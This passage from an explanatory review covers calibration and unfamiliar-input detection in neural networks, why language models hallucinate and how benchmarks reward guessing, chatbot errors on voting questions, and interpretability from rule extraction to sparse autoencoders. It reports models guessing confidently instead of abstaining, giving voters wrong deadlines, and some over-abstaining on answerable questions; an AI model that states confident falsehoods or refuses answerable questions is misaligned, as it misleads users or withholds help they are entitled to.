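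P(unknown | x) = p(x | unknown) P(unknown) / [p(x | unknown) P(unknown) + p(x | known) P(known)].

If unknown states have a prior probability of 20% and a density of 0.01 everywhere, the probability that a reading comes from an unknown state is 0.25% (0.002/0.802) where the known states have a density of 1, and 96% where their density is 0.0001. In a test at the antenna, the combined system reported an unknown state between the eighth and tenth minutes, and the sensor records turned out to contain large disturbances that nobody had noticed. Without the second model, the classifier had also detected something abnormal, but identified it as one of the three known faults.

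The method requires the designer to assume a density for data of unknown origin, which Smyth considered "basically ill-posed". Densities are also hard to estimate with many inputs, so the second model used only 2 of the 12 measurements. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) took a similar approach to monitoring oil flow in pipelines. It estimated the density by placing a small bump on every training example and adding the bumps up. Bishop considered new kinds of input an important source of error in networks that had passed their tests.

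In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau detected unfamiliar scenes without estimating densities. He gave the driving network ALVINN a second set of outputs and trained it to reproduce the camera image from its few hidden units. These units could encode the usual road edges and lane markings but little else, so a poor copy indicated an unfamiliar scene. On a quarter-mile stretch that changed from one lane to two, the copying error and the steering error had a correlation of 0.92. The van slowed down when the copy was poor, and it used the same measure to choose between networks trained for different roads. Pomerleau attributed the success to the small number of hidden units and the narrow range of training scenes. If that is right, the method should work less well in a large network with varied training, which can copy unfamiliar scenes too.

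### Calibration in larger image classifiers

Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping predictions with similar confidence, taking the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging these differences weighted by group size. Suppose a classifier makes 600 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 84% are correct, and 400 at 60% confidence, of which 65% are correct. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6 percentage points. Overconfidence and underconfidence both raise this number, so it doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident.

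In 2017 scale seemed to have made calibration worse. Guo and colleagues compared small networks of the kind used to read digits in the 1990s with much deeper image networks, and found the newer ones more accurate but far more overconfident, even on test images like those in training. A 110-layer network had a calibration error of about 16.5 percentage points on photographs in 100 categories. Such networks were large enough to classify nearly every training image correctly, and further training could still lower the training loss by raising their confidence. This violates one of Richard and Lippmann's conditions, because a network that has fitted all its examples learns nothing more from them about how often it is wrong on new ones.

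Guo and colleagues also found that one extra number corrected most of the miscalibration. Temperature scaling divides every total that reaches the output units by the same constant T, chosen on a separate set of images that serves the same purpose as Denker and LeCun's calibration set. With T = 2, a total of 4 becomes 2, and the confidence falls from 98% to 88%. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error to about 1.3 points. Unlike MacKay's κ, T is the same for every input, so it can't adjust for how sparse the data are near a particular input.

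By 2021 the trend had changed. Minderer and colleagues tested a wide range of image classifiers and found that the newest ones, including transformers with extensive pretraining, were among the best calibrated as well as the most accurate. Within a family, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on familiar images but better calibrated on images altered by blur, noise and other corruptions. The result on corrupted images bears directly on the early warning because those images lie farther from the training data.

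In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner found that several large pretrained image models were underconfident rather than overconfident on familiar images, and that their calibration improved under distribution shift. Corrections such as temperature scaling worked well on familiar images but became less reliable as the shift grew, and sometimes made calibration worse. In 2023 Tu, Deng and Gedeon found that CLIP models, which match images with captions, were not always better calibrated than ordinary classifiers. Their calibration depended heavily on which collection of captioned images they had learned from.

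Large pretrained classifiers are therefore largely free of overconfidence on familiar images, or are instead underconfident, which is easy to correct. On images that differ moderately from the training data, overconfidence has decreased as models have grown, but developers can't rely on a correction fitted to familiar images to remove what remains.

### Confidence on meaningless and unfamiliar images

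In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune repeatedly made random changes to images, keeping those that raised a network's confidence. The resulting images were patterns of static and wavy lines, but standard image classifiers labeled them as digits, animals or household objects, often with more than 99% confidence. This repeated Linden and Kindermann's result in networks with tens of millions of weights. Nguyen and colleagues also tried negative training, adding the generated images to the training set as an extra class. New images generated the same way fooled the retrained digit network as easily as before. But for a network trained on 1,000 kinds of photographs, median confidence on newly generated images fell from about 88% to 12%.

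Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf turned the geometric explanation into a theorem in 2019. It applies to ReLU networks, whose units output the larger of zero and their total input, and which had become the most common kind. As an input moves away from the data in a straight line, it reaches a distance beyond which no unit switches between zero and non-zero. From there, each class's score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the top two scores keeps growing, except in special cases such as ties. In a two-class network, a gap of 2 gives 88% confidence and a gap of 20 gives more than 99.999999%. This holds regardless of how much training data or how many weights the network has. But pixel values have a limited range, so a real image can't be arbitrarily far from the data, and the theorem does not directly cover transformers, which rescale their activations at every layer.

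Inversion still works on transformers. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) applied it to two that they had fine-tuned to read digits, one with roughly 5 million weights and one, DINOv3-Base, with roughly 85 million. The larger model was more accurate on real digits, at 99.8% against 95.7%. For each model and every digit, they found random-looking images to which the model assigned a probability of at least 0.9 for that digit and at most 0.1 for each of the others. The images for the larger model looked even less like digits.

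For simpler networks, Pattichis and colleagues worked backward one layer at a time, using the fact that many changes to a layer's input leave its output the same. A unit that adds two inputs with equal weights gives the same total for 3 and 1 as for 2 and 2. When a layer receives 784 pixels and has far fewer units, a great many such changes are possible, and noise made up of them makes an image unrecognizable without affecting the network's answer. The resulting images still looked somewhat like digits when the network had one layer of weights, but they looked random when it had two or six, although the deeper networks classified real digits more accurately.

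In *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) trained a second network to produce many such images. It generated them for every class in four standard image collections, and small classifiers assigned them to those classes with near-perfect confidence. Suhail and Sethi concluded that high confidence is no evidence that an input resembles the training data.

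These experiments prove that such images exist, but not that a classifier is likely to be given one. The researchers searched for them deliberately, and the published search method for transformers sets no limit on pixel values, so no camera may be able to produce some of the images, although Vasconcelos's inversions did keep pixels within their normal range. Both 2025–26 studies also used classifiers that could not answer "none of these". The failure has persisted in the form that Linden and Kindermann described, and the limited comparison of two transformers gives no sign that size removes it. Tiny changes that make a network misclassify a real image are a related but separate problem.

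Scale has helped networks recognize unfamiliar photographs that weren't designed to fool them. In 2021 Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan tested whether a classifier trained on one collection of small photographs could recognize that images from a similar collection didn't belong to any of its classes. Their score was the probability that the classifier would rate a random outside image as less familiar than a random inside one. The best earlier result was about 85%, and large transformers pretrained on millions of other photographs exceeded 96%. But pretraining had probably included many of the outside objects. The models had become better at recognizing that an object was not part of their current task, which is easier than recognizing something entirely new.

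Density models have not provided the general solution that Smyth's and Bishop's work might have suggested. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues trained large networks to estimate the density of photographs of animals and vehicles. The networks assigned higher densities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to photographs like those they were trained on. The pictures of house numbers were smoother and simpler, and this affected the estimates more than what the pictures showed. Smyth had avoided this kind of problem by choosing 2 informative measurements out of 12, but a system that works on raw pixels can't do that.

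### What became of the Bayesian remedies

MacKay's diagnosis has largely held up, but his full remedy has not been as widely adopted. Most developers of large classifiers still train one network and, if they correct its confidence at all, use temperature scaling. The obvious obstacle is the amount of computation, since a full description of the uncertainty in a billion weights needs a number for every pair of weights, or about half a quintillion numbers. Researchers have therefore looked for approximations that require less computation.

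The most successful method is the ensemble, which averages separately trained networks, as Kim and colleagues did on repeated text. Ovadia and colleagues compared methods on progressively corrupted images in 2019 and found that ensembles kept their calibration best, and that the first five networks gave most of the benefit. Temperature scaling did well on familiar images but poorly on badly corrupted ones. An ensemble captures some of the variety among good weight settings that a single bell curve misses, although its inventors did not present it as a Bayesian method.

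In 2020, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig applied MacKay's formula to only the last layer of weights, which takes little computation. They proved that this keeps confidence from approaching 100% as an input moves away from the data. In the earlier example, a and s were both 4. At ten times the distance, both are about 40, and the ordinary output is indistinguishable from 100%. The moderated output is f(40/√(1 + 200π)), or about 83%, and it stays there at any greater distance. Moderation therefore prevents near-certainty but does not bring the output down to 50%, so a user who accepts answers above 80% would still accept this one.

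A more thorough Bayesian treatment can even do worse under distribution shift. In 2021 Izmailov and colleagues used hundreds of specialized processors to average over the weights of fairly small networks as exactly as they could, with a sampling method that Neal had brought to neural networks in the 1990s. This did better than ordinary training on familiar images but was less accurate on corrupted ones. A follow-up study traced the problem to inputs that never vary in training, such as the corner pixels of digit images, which are always blank. The training data don't constrain the weights from these pixels, so the Bayesian average includes arbitrary values for them, just as the weights from Marcus's unused input unit kept their random starting values. When noise turns the pixels on, these weights send arbitrary signals into the network. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks the weights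 toward zero, so the noise has little effect.

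## Whether language models know when they do not know

The classifiers that MacKay warned about choose from a fixed list of classes, but a language model can write anything. It may therefore produce a false birthday, court case or book title where its training text contains little evidence. A wrong answer with no sign of doubt is a confident error, which people often call a hallucination when it comes from a language model. The alternative is abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know".

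### Default assignment

In the 1986 Parallel Distributed Processing volumes, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton described how a network can fill in a missing fact with a plausible value from similar cases. They called this "default assignment" and presented it as a strength. Their example network stored facts about 27 members of two fictitious gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. It had a unit for each person and a unit for each property, such as "burglar" or "in their 20s". Activating a person's unit activated that person's properties, and activating a property partly activated everyone who had it.

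Lance is a married Jet in his 20s with a junior high school education, and works as a burglar. McClelland and colleagues simulated a network with no record of his occupation. Lance's other four properties became active and partly activated the people who shared them. Four of the five people who share at least three of these properties are burglars and the fifth is a drug pusher, so the network correctly filled in "burglar".

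The same procedure can create a false memory. Greg, a pusher, is also a married Jet in his 20s, but he went to high school. If the network had no record of his occupation, the closest matches would be two burglars (John and Lance), a bookie (Pete) and another pusher (Fred). By this count, "burglar" gets twice as much support as either alternative, so the network would probably fill in "burglar" for Greg. The mechanism treats Greg and Lance the same way. McClelland and colleagues conceded that a filled-in value could be wrong, but they expected people who are alike in known respects to be alike in others too.

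The network's activations can still indicate uncertainty. Five Jets work in each of the three occupations, so activating only "Jet" leaves all three occupation units weakly active. Together, these activations show that the network has no answer, but reading only the strongest one still gives an occupation.

### How a calibrated model can state falsehoods

A language model's output has a similar gap between what the network computes and what the user sees. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program then picks one, often at random in proportion to these probabilities. Suppose a model has learned nothing about someone's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, because each date will be right in about one of 365 such cases. But the user sees only one date, which will be wrong in about 364 of 365 cases.

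In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The disagreement between the answers shows uncertainty that no single answer expressed, and some methods for detecting hallucinations work by asking the same question repeatedly.

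In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model's probabilities contain useful information about its reliability. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, their largest model, with 52 billion weights, was well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. They also had models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true, and larger models judged better. They then trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. The predictions worked well on questions like those in training, but were less well calibrated on new kinds of tasks.

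OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The calibration error was 0.7 percentage points after pretraining and 7.4 points after training on human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Kadavath's group had also found worse calibration after such training, and had largely corrected it by adjusting a single temperature, the same remedy that worked for image classifiers. So the later training seems to have distorted the model's information about its own uncertainty without destroying it.

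Both studies mostly concern questions that came with answer options or a request for a confidence estimate. In ordinary use the model gets neither, and has to produce "I don't know" without being prompted.

### Why pretraining leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues argue that current training makes this unlikely. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from text that states them.
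2. Pretraining makes a model imitate its training text, which usually states such facts and seldom admits ignorance.
3. Most tests of language models give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.
4. Developers tune and compare their models on those tests.

The first two premises explain why a pretrained model makes confident errors, and the other two why later training does not remove them.

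The first half rests on a theorem. Kalai and colleagues use the language model as a classifier, which accepts an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible wrong answers. They imagine testing this classifier on a mixture of half true answers and half random errors. Then

share of false answers ≥ 2m − V/E − δ.

The classifier's error rate is m, and V is the number of valid answers, which is two if "I don't know" counts as valid. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model produces answers to which it assigns a probability above 1/E with how often those answers appear in the training text.

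For a birthday, E is 364. If a model gives every date a probability of 1/365, each probability is just below the threshold, so the model's classifier rejects every date, including the right one. Then m is 50% and δ is zero. The theorem guarantees that at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, of the model's answers are false, and the true figure is 99.7%. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but if the training text always gives a date, its δ is 1 and the theorem no longer guarantees any errors. Pretraining discourages a large δ, because a model with one could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

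The number of such errors depends on how many facts are rare. Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that Alan Turing devised, in which the share of observations that occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. A birdwatcher who has recorded 100 birds, 20 of them the only one of their species, has about a 20% chance that the next bird belongs to a new species. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday never appears. The exact result is

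share of false answers ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of statements that appear once and N is the number of statements. With s = 20% and 100 million statements, the two middle terms come to about 2 percentage points, so a calibrated model gives false birthdays at least 18% of the time. The number of weights does not appear in the formula. A larger model can memorize more of the facts in its training text, but it can't infer an arbitrary fact that is missing from it.

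Kalai and colleagues proved their theorem for models that still imitate their training text, and they do not conclude that hallucination is inevitable. A question-and-answer database that replies "I don't know" to any other question never hallucinates. Later training could in principle teach a language model to abstain too.

### How tests reward guessing

If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Even guessing someone's birthday at random therefore scores higher on average than saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine were graded this way. The tenth used a rubric that gave partial credit for admitting ignorance, but it may have given less than for a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

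The training that Richard and Lippmann analyzed rewards a model for assigning accurate probabilities to its answers, but scoring only by the number of right answers gives a lucky guess the same credit as a correct answer to which the model assigned a high probability.

Kalai and colleagues propose to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the instructions state openly. An answer with probability p of being right then earns

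p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore pays only when p is above t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so an answer at 80% confidence earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and one at 70% earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points.

In a post accompanying the paper, OpenAI illustrated the problem by comparing two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead. If each correct answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Both would have scored higher by abstaining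 on every question, which scores zero.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) found a similar contrast between two small models from different companies. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each accurately described 38.8% of the people and things in the test, but Llama hallucinated in 30% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained more often.

### Objections to the argument

These comparisons show that accuracy can hide large differences in error, but they don't prove that such tests cause hallucination. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts the argument from scoring but limits its scope. The argument applies most strictly to multiple-choice questions, where a model with no knowledge still gains by guessing. On open questions, guessing raises the expected score only if the model has some information. A test also shapes a model's weights directly only if developers use it in training. Otherwise it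 influences the model through developers' decisions about which version to release, and Kalai and colleagues offer little direct evidence of how strong that influence is.

Another objection concerns the meaning of "false". *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala, which the 2025 paper extends, defines truth only by the documents a model learns from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a correct one. This matters more for a model that proves a new theorem, which would count as a hallucination, than for birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts.

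A penalty for errors can also make models too cautious. *Know2Guess* (2026) mixes questions a model should be able to answer with questions on which it should abstain. Qwen3-8B abstained on every question it should have, but also on 36% of those it should have been able to answer. In *KGHaluBench*, three models declined about half of all questions. Changing the scoring rewards a model for telling the two kinds of question apart, but does not by itself enable it to do so.

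Kalai and colleagues add that access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still improves the expected score whenever the search finds nothing conclusive. They also acknowledge that real answers don't fit neatly into right, wrong and "I don't know". A biography may contain one false date among fifty true statements, and a cautious writer can omit a detail or give a range.

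### Whether larger models abstain less

In 2024 Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported in *Nature* that several families of language models had become less reliable as they were made larger and trained to follow instructions. Early models often avoided a question, for example with an irrelevant reply. Later models much more often gave sensible-looking wrong answers, and people checking the answers frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions. The group later collected examples of the same behavior in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, but described these as anecdotal. Many of the models had changed in both size and later training, so it is hard to tell which change made them less reliable.

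In *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, asked models without search access 6,000 factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention earns zero, with the total scaled to run from −100 to 100. This scoring corresponds to t = 0.5 in the formula above. The instructions, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. When the test launched in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8.

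The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. A model with 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88% therefore answers about 40% of all questions wrongly (0.46 × 0.88). The figures below for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and those for GPT-5.5 from an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. The figures for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 come from a September report by Artificial Analysis (2026), and those for Fable 5.2 from the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other columns or from the net score.

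| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | about 86% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (new questions) | 79% | about 57% | 12% |

The leading models now give far fewer wrong answers than a year ago, mainly because they know more. Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, on a revised set of questions that is harder for most models. But on more than half of the questions it fails, it still gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

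Some updates have made models guess more often. Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 percentage points more right answers than Fable 5 and 1.8 points more wrong ones, as one would expect from extra guesses at 50% confidence. The net score did not change, because each wrong answer loses the one point that a right answer gains. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 also answers more often when uncertain than its predecessor did, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%. Its net score still rose by 7, so the extra answers helped under this scoring.

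The hallucination rate used in such comparisons is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, so it can rise even when a model makes no additional errors. Fable 5.2 does not correctly answer about 21 questions in every 100. It answers 12 of those wrongly and does not answer the other 9, which gives a rate of 57%. If a new version answered 3 of those 9 correctly and changed nothing else, the rate would rise to 67% (12 out of 18). Zhou's group relied partly on a similar measure. According to OODA Loop's *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense*, the group found that wrong answers made up a growing fraction of all responses that were not accurate. Part of such a trend can come from models learning the answers to questions they used to avoid.

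A developer can reverse the trend. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on the current leaderboard, at 4%, about a year after Gemini 3 Pro's 88%. The questions changed in between, but that alone is unlikely to account for so large a drop. A low rate can come with fewer correct answers, however, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Neither Gemini 4 model has one of the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so with a hallucination rate of 4%, each answers at most about 66% of the questions correctly.

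Which of these models is more reliable depends on the penalty for an error. At a penalty of 9 points, Fable 5.2's answers would earn 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, less than the 0 it would earn by answering nothing. A model told about the penalty might answer fewer questions, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold.

Size affects knowledge much more clearly than it affects abstention. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a strong relationship between size and accuracy among open-weight models. But LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion weights, has a hallucination rate of 8%, lower than that of most models many times its size. In *Know2Guess*, Llama-3-8B abstained on just 11% of the questions that called for it, while Qwen3-8B, which is about as large, abstained on all of them. The *K2-Horizon* comparison of models with 30 to 39 billion weights found a similarly wide range.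 Later training most plausibly explains such differences, and probably much of what Zhou's group found.

Language models have a new form of the old problem of overconfidence where data are sparse. MacKay's explanation still applies, because training data constrain a model least on rare facts. But a pretrained model's probabilities can be well calibrated while its written answers express no doubt. The remedy now depends as much on what developers reward as on how well a network estimates its own uncertainty.

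Developers have recently had somewhat more reason to care whether their models abstain when they do not know an answer. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the hallucination rate 5% of the weight in its main ranking of models. Accuracy on the same questions counts for 10%, and most of the remaining 85% is for success at other tasks. This partly follows the advice of Kalai and colleagues, who wanted the main tests to reward appropriate abstention and thought adding separate hallucination tests would achieve little.

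### Wrong answers to voters

Chatbots in everyday use can usually search the web, so testing them from memory alone may exaggerate how often they mislead people. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarizes a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. The researchers asked them common questions from Google's search suggestions about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have caused someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

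McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that Anthropic questioned the result for Claude because part of the test had used a developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit behind the test replied that Claude had done about as badly on its ordinary website. In a separate study, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), ISD judged 12% of answers to general English questions inaccurate or outdated, and another 16% incomplete or unclear.

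The chatbots in Gardner's test made these errors even though they cited about ten sources per answer and election offices publish their deadlines. An outdated deadline was once correct, so a model may have good evidence for it and still be wrong. Telling the model to abstain below 75% confidence would not help if its confidence in the old deadline is 95%. It would have to check whether its source is still current.

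The chatbots also did not abstain consistently. They refused or otherwise failed to answer 32% of the questions about voting when asked in Spanish, but only 14% of the same questions when asked in English. The facts were the same in both languages, so something other than how hard they were to find affected whether the chatbots replied.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found errors that look more like default assignment. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate. But where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several models gave one nation's rules as if they applied to all four, much as the gang network would have filled in Greg's occupation with that of his neighbors.

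## The claim that trained networks cannot be understood

When a chatbot gives a voter the wrong rule, no one can look up the reason in its weights. Early researchers had the same trouble with far smaller networks. Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, called neural networks "black boxes" because their decisions came without explanations, and considered this one of their main practical drawbacks. The phrase combines three claims that different people made and that need different tests.

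Smolensky wrote that a network typically uses the activities of many units to represent what a symbolic program represents with one symbol. In his account, each unit still stood for a fine-grained feature, below the level of the concepts that people consciously use. This is weaker than the claim, often attributed to advocates of distributed representation, that a single unit has no meaning of its own. The roboticist Sebastian Thrun came closer to that claim in 1994, when he wrote in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* that hidden units in such networks "typically do not represent clear, logical entities".

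Another claim is that no compact set of rules describes what a network does. Thrun doubted that anyone would ever find a way to turn arbitrary networks into short, accurate rule sets, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description".

McCloskey, who with Cohen had reported catastrophic interference, argued in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that a network that performs a task is neither a theory of how people perform it nor a simulation of such a theory. Suppose a psychologist trains a network to read words aloud and finds that it makes human-like mistakes. The mistakes could come from the psychologist's ideas about reading, but also from the learning procedure, the number of hidden units or the choice of training words. Until someone works out which, the network itself needs explaining. McCloskey thought that networks could still help researchers develop theories.

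### Hidden units that people could read

The strong claim about single units was already false for some networks of the 1980s. In 1986 Hinton trained a network on two identically structured family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "father", the network had to output the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that Colin was English or that he was younger than his father, James.

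The 24 person units fed a layer of only six hidden units, so training favored properties that many people share. According to Baron, one hidden unit encoded nationality, with weights of opposite sign for corresponding people in the two family trees, another encoded generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. A father has the same nationality as his child and belongs to the previous generation, and a network that encodes both properties can learn this once instead of separately for every person.

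Baron's survey gives two more examples. Gorman and Sejnowski trained a network with three hidden units to distinguish the sonar echoes of a metal cylinder from those of a rock. The hidden units responded to echoes concentrated in a narrow band of frequencies, which usually came from the rock. If none responded, the network classified the echo as the cylinder's. Bochereau and Bourgine trained a network to make the opening bid in bridge. One hidden unit tracked the number of points in the hand, and others each tracked the number of cards in one suit.

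These networks were small, and researchers had little reason to publish the ones they couldn't interpret. Baron also pointed out that interpreting a network depended on knowing its subject, so success with a bridge network didn't help anyone interpret a sonar network. This was one reason to look for a general method that would turn any network into rules.

### Extracting rules

Stephen Gallant's 1988 medical system could justify a conclusion with an if-then rule, and doctors judged its rules reasonable. Its inputs were +1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for unknown. Suppose a unit has four inputs, all true, with weights of 4, 3, 1 and 1. The first contributes 4, but the other three could outweigh it if they were false (3 + 1 + 1 = 5). The first two together contribute 7, and the other two could subtract at most 2, so the system would print the rule "If the first and second are true, conclude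 that this unit is true."

The method produces short rules only when a few weights dominate. For example, a unit with 20 equally weighted inputs might turn on when more than half of them are true. One English sentence is enough to describe this unit, but the method produces 167,960 rules, one for each way to choose 11 inputs from 20. Whether a compact description exists therefore depends partly on the language used to write it.

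Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995) distinguished methods that translate each unit into rules from methods that only describe how a network's outputs depend on its inputs. Thrun's method is the second kind. It proves rules of the form "if every input lies within these ranges, the answer is yes". It gives each unit a range of possible activations, called a validity interval, assumes the rule is false, and repeatedly narrows the ranges. If this produces a contradiction, the rule must be true.

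A small network that decides whether a robot arm's position is safe can illustrate this. The inputs x and y are the angles of two joints, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. There are two hidden units and one output unit:

h₁ = f(8x − 4), h₂ = f(8y − 4), output = f(6h₁ + 6h₂ − 5),

where f(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), as in MacKay's classifier. A position counts as safe if the output is above 0.5, which requires 6h₁ + 6h₂ − 5 to be above zero.

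The rule "if x is at least 0.8, the position is safe" holds for all the infinitely many positions it covers. When x is at least 0.8, h₁ is at least f(2.4), or 0.917. Since y can be anything, h₂ is only certain to be at least f(−4), or 0.018. The total is therefore at least 6 × 0.917 + 6 × 0.018 − 5 = 0.61, and an unsafe position would need a total of zero or less.

The rule "if x is at least 0.5, the position is safe" produces no contradiction, because the total could be as low as −1.89. But the method can also work backward. In an unsafe position, 6h₁ + 6h₂ is at most 5. Since h₁ is at least 0.5, h₂ can be at most 1/3, so y is at most about 0.413. The method can therefore prove that if x is at least 0.5 and y is at least 0.42, the position is safe.

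Thrun applied the method to a network that had learned the geometry of a real robot arm with five joints. One rule required only that two of the angles stay below 90.5 and 27.3 degrees, and it covered 17.1% of all positions. Most rules covered far less. On average, the first 10 rules covered 30.2% of positions, the first 1,000 covered 61.6% and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. The network had only about 50 adjustable numbers, which were a much shorter description than the rules.

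### Why rule extraction did not carry over to large networks

Thrun thought his method was promising for deep networks because its rules are exact, so errors don't accumulate from layer to layer. But his results suggested why it would not scale. Each rule describes a box, while the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so the boxes near the boundary have to be small. Halving their width multiplies the number needed to line the boundary by 2⁴, or 16, for five joints, and by 2⁷⁸³ for an image of 784 pixels.

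Depth causes another problem, because each further layer adds combinations of activations that the ranges allow but no input can cause. For example, if one hidden unit is active only when a second is inactive, separate ranges for the two units still allow both to be active. Repeated narrowing removes some of these impossible combinations, but Thrun acknowledged that the remaining ones could keep the method from proving correct rules. Even a correct rule about an image would be hard to understand, since it would consist of brightness ranges for hundreds of pixels.

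Some researchers instead designed networks to be readable from the start. McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky repeatedly moved the weights of their network, RuleNet, to values that had a symbolic meaning during training. In tests on strings of letters, RuleNet recovered exactly as many rules as the researchers had used to generate the data. The method requires knowing in advance what kind of rule to expect, and nobody knows that for a language model. Interval methods are still used, but more narrowly, to prove that no tiny change to a particular image can alter a classifier's answer.

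### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

Researchers who study large models mostly gave up on if-then rules and looked for meaningful parts instead. The obvious candidates were single hidden units, which they call neurons, but early results were discouraging. One neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes two attempts in 2023 to interpret neurons in language models. In Anthropic's study of a small model, the rater could not form any hypothesis about the median neuron. OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

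The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons. For example, two neurons can store three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is active, the value along its direction is 1 and the value along each of the other two is −0.5. A cutoff at zero removes the negative values. If two concepts are active together, the value for each falls to 0.5. Superposition therefore works well when concepts rarely occur together, but no neuron has a simple meaning.

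A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. From a layer's activations x it computes a much larger set of numbers z, called features, and then uses these to rebuild x as closely as it can. Training minimizes

|x − rebuilt x|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …),

where no feature can be negative. The first term penalizes a poor copy, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they held it at a high value, the model claimed to be the bridge, so the feature influenced the model's behavior and didn't just accompany the topic.

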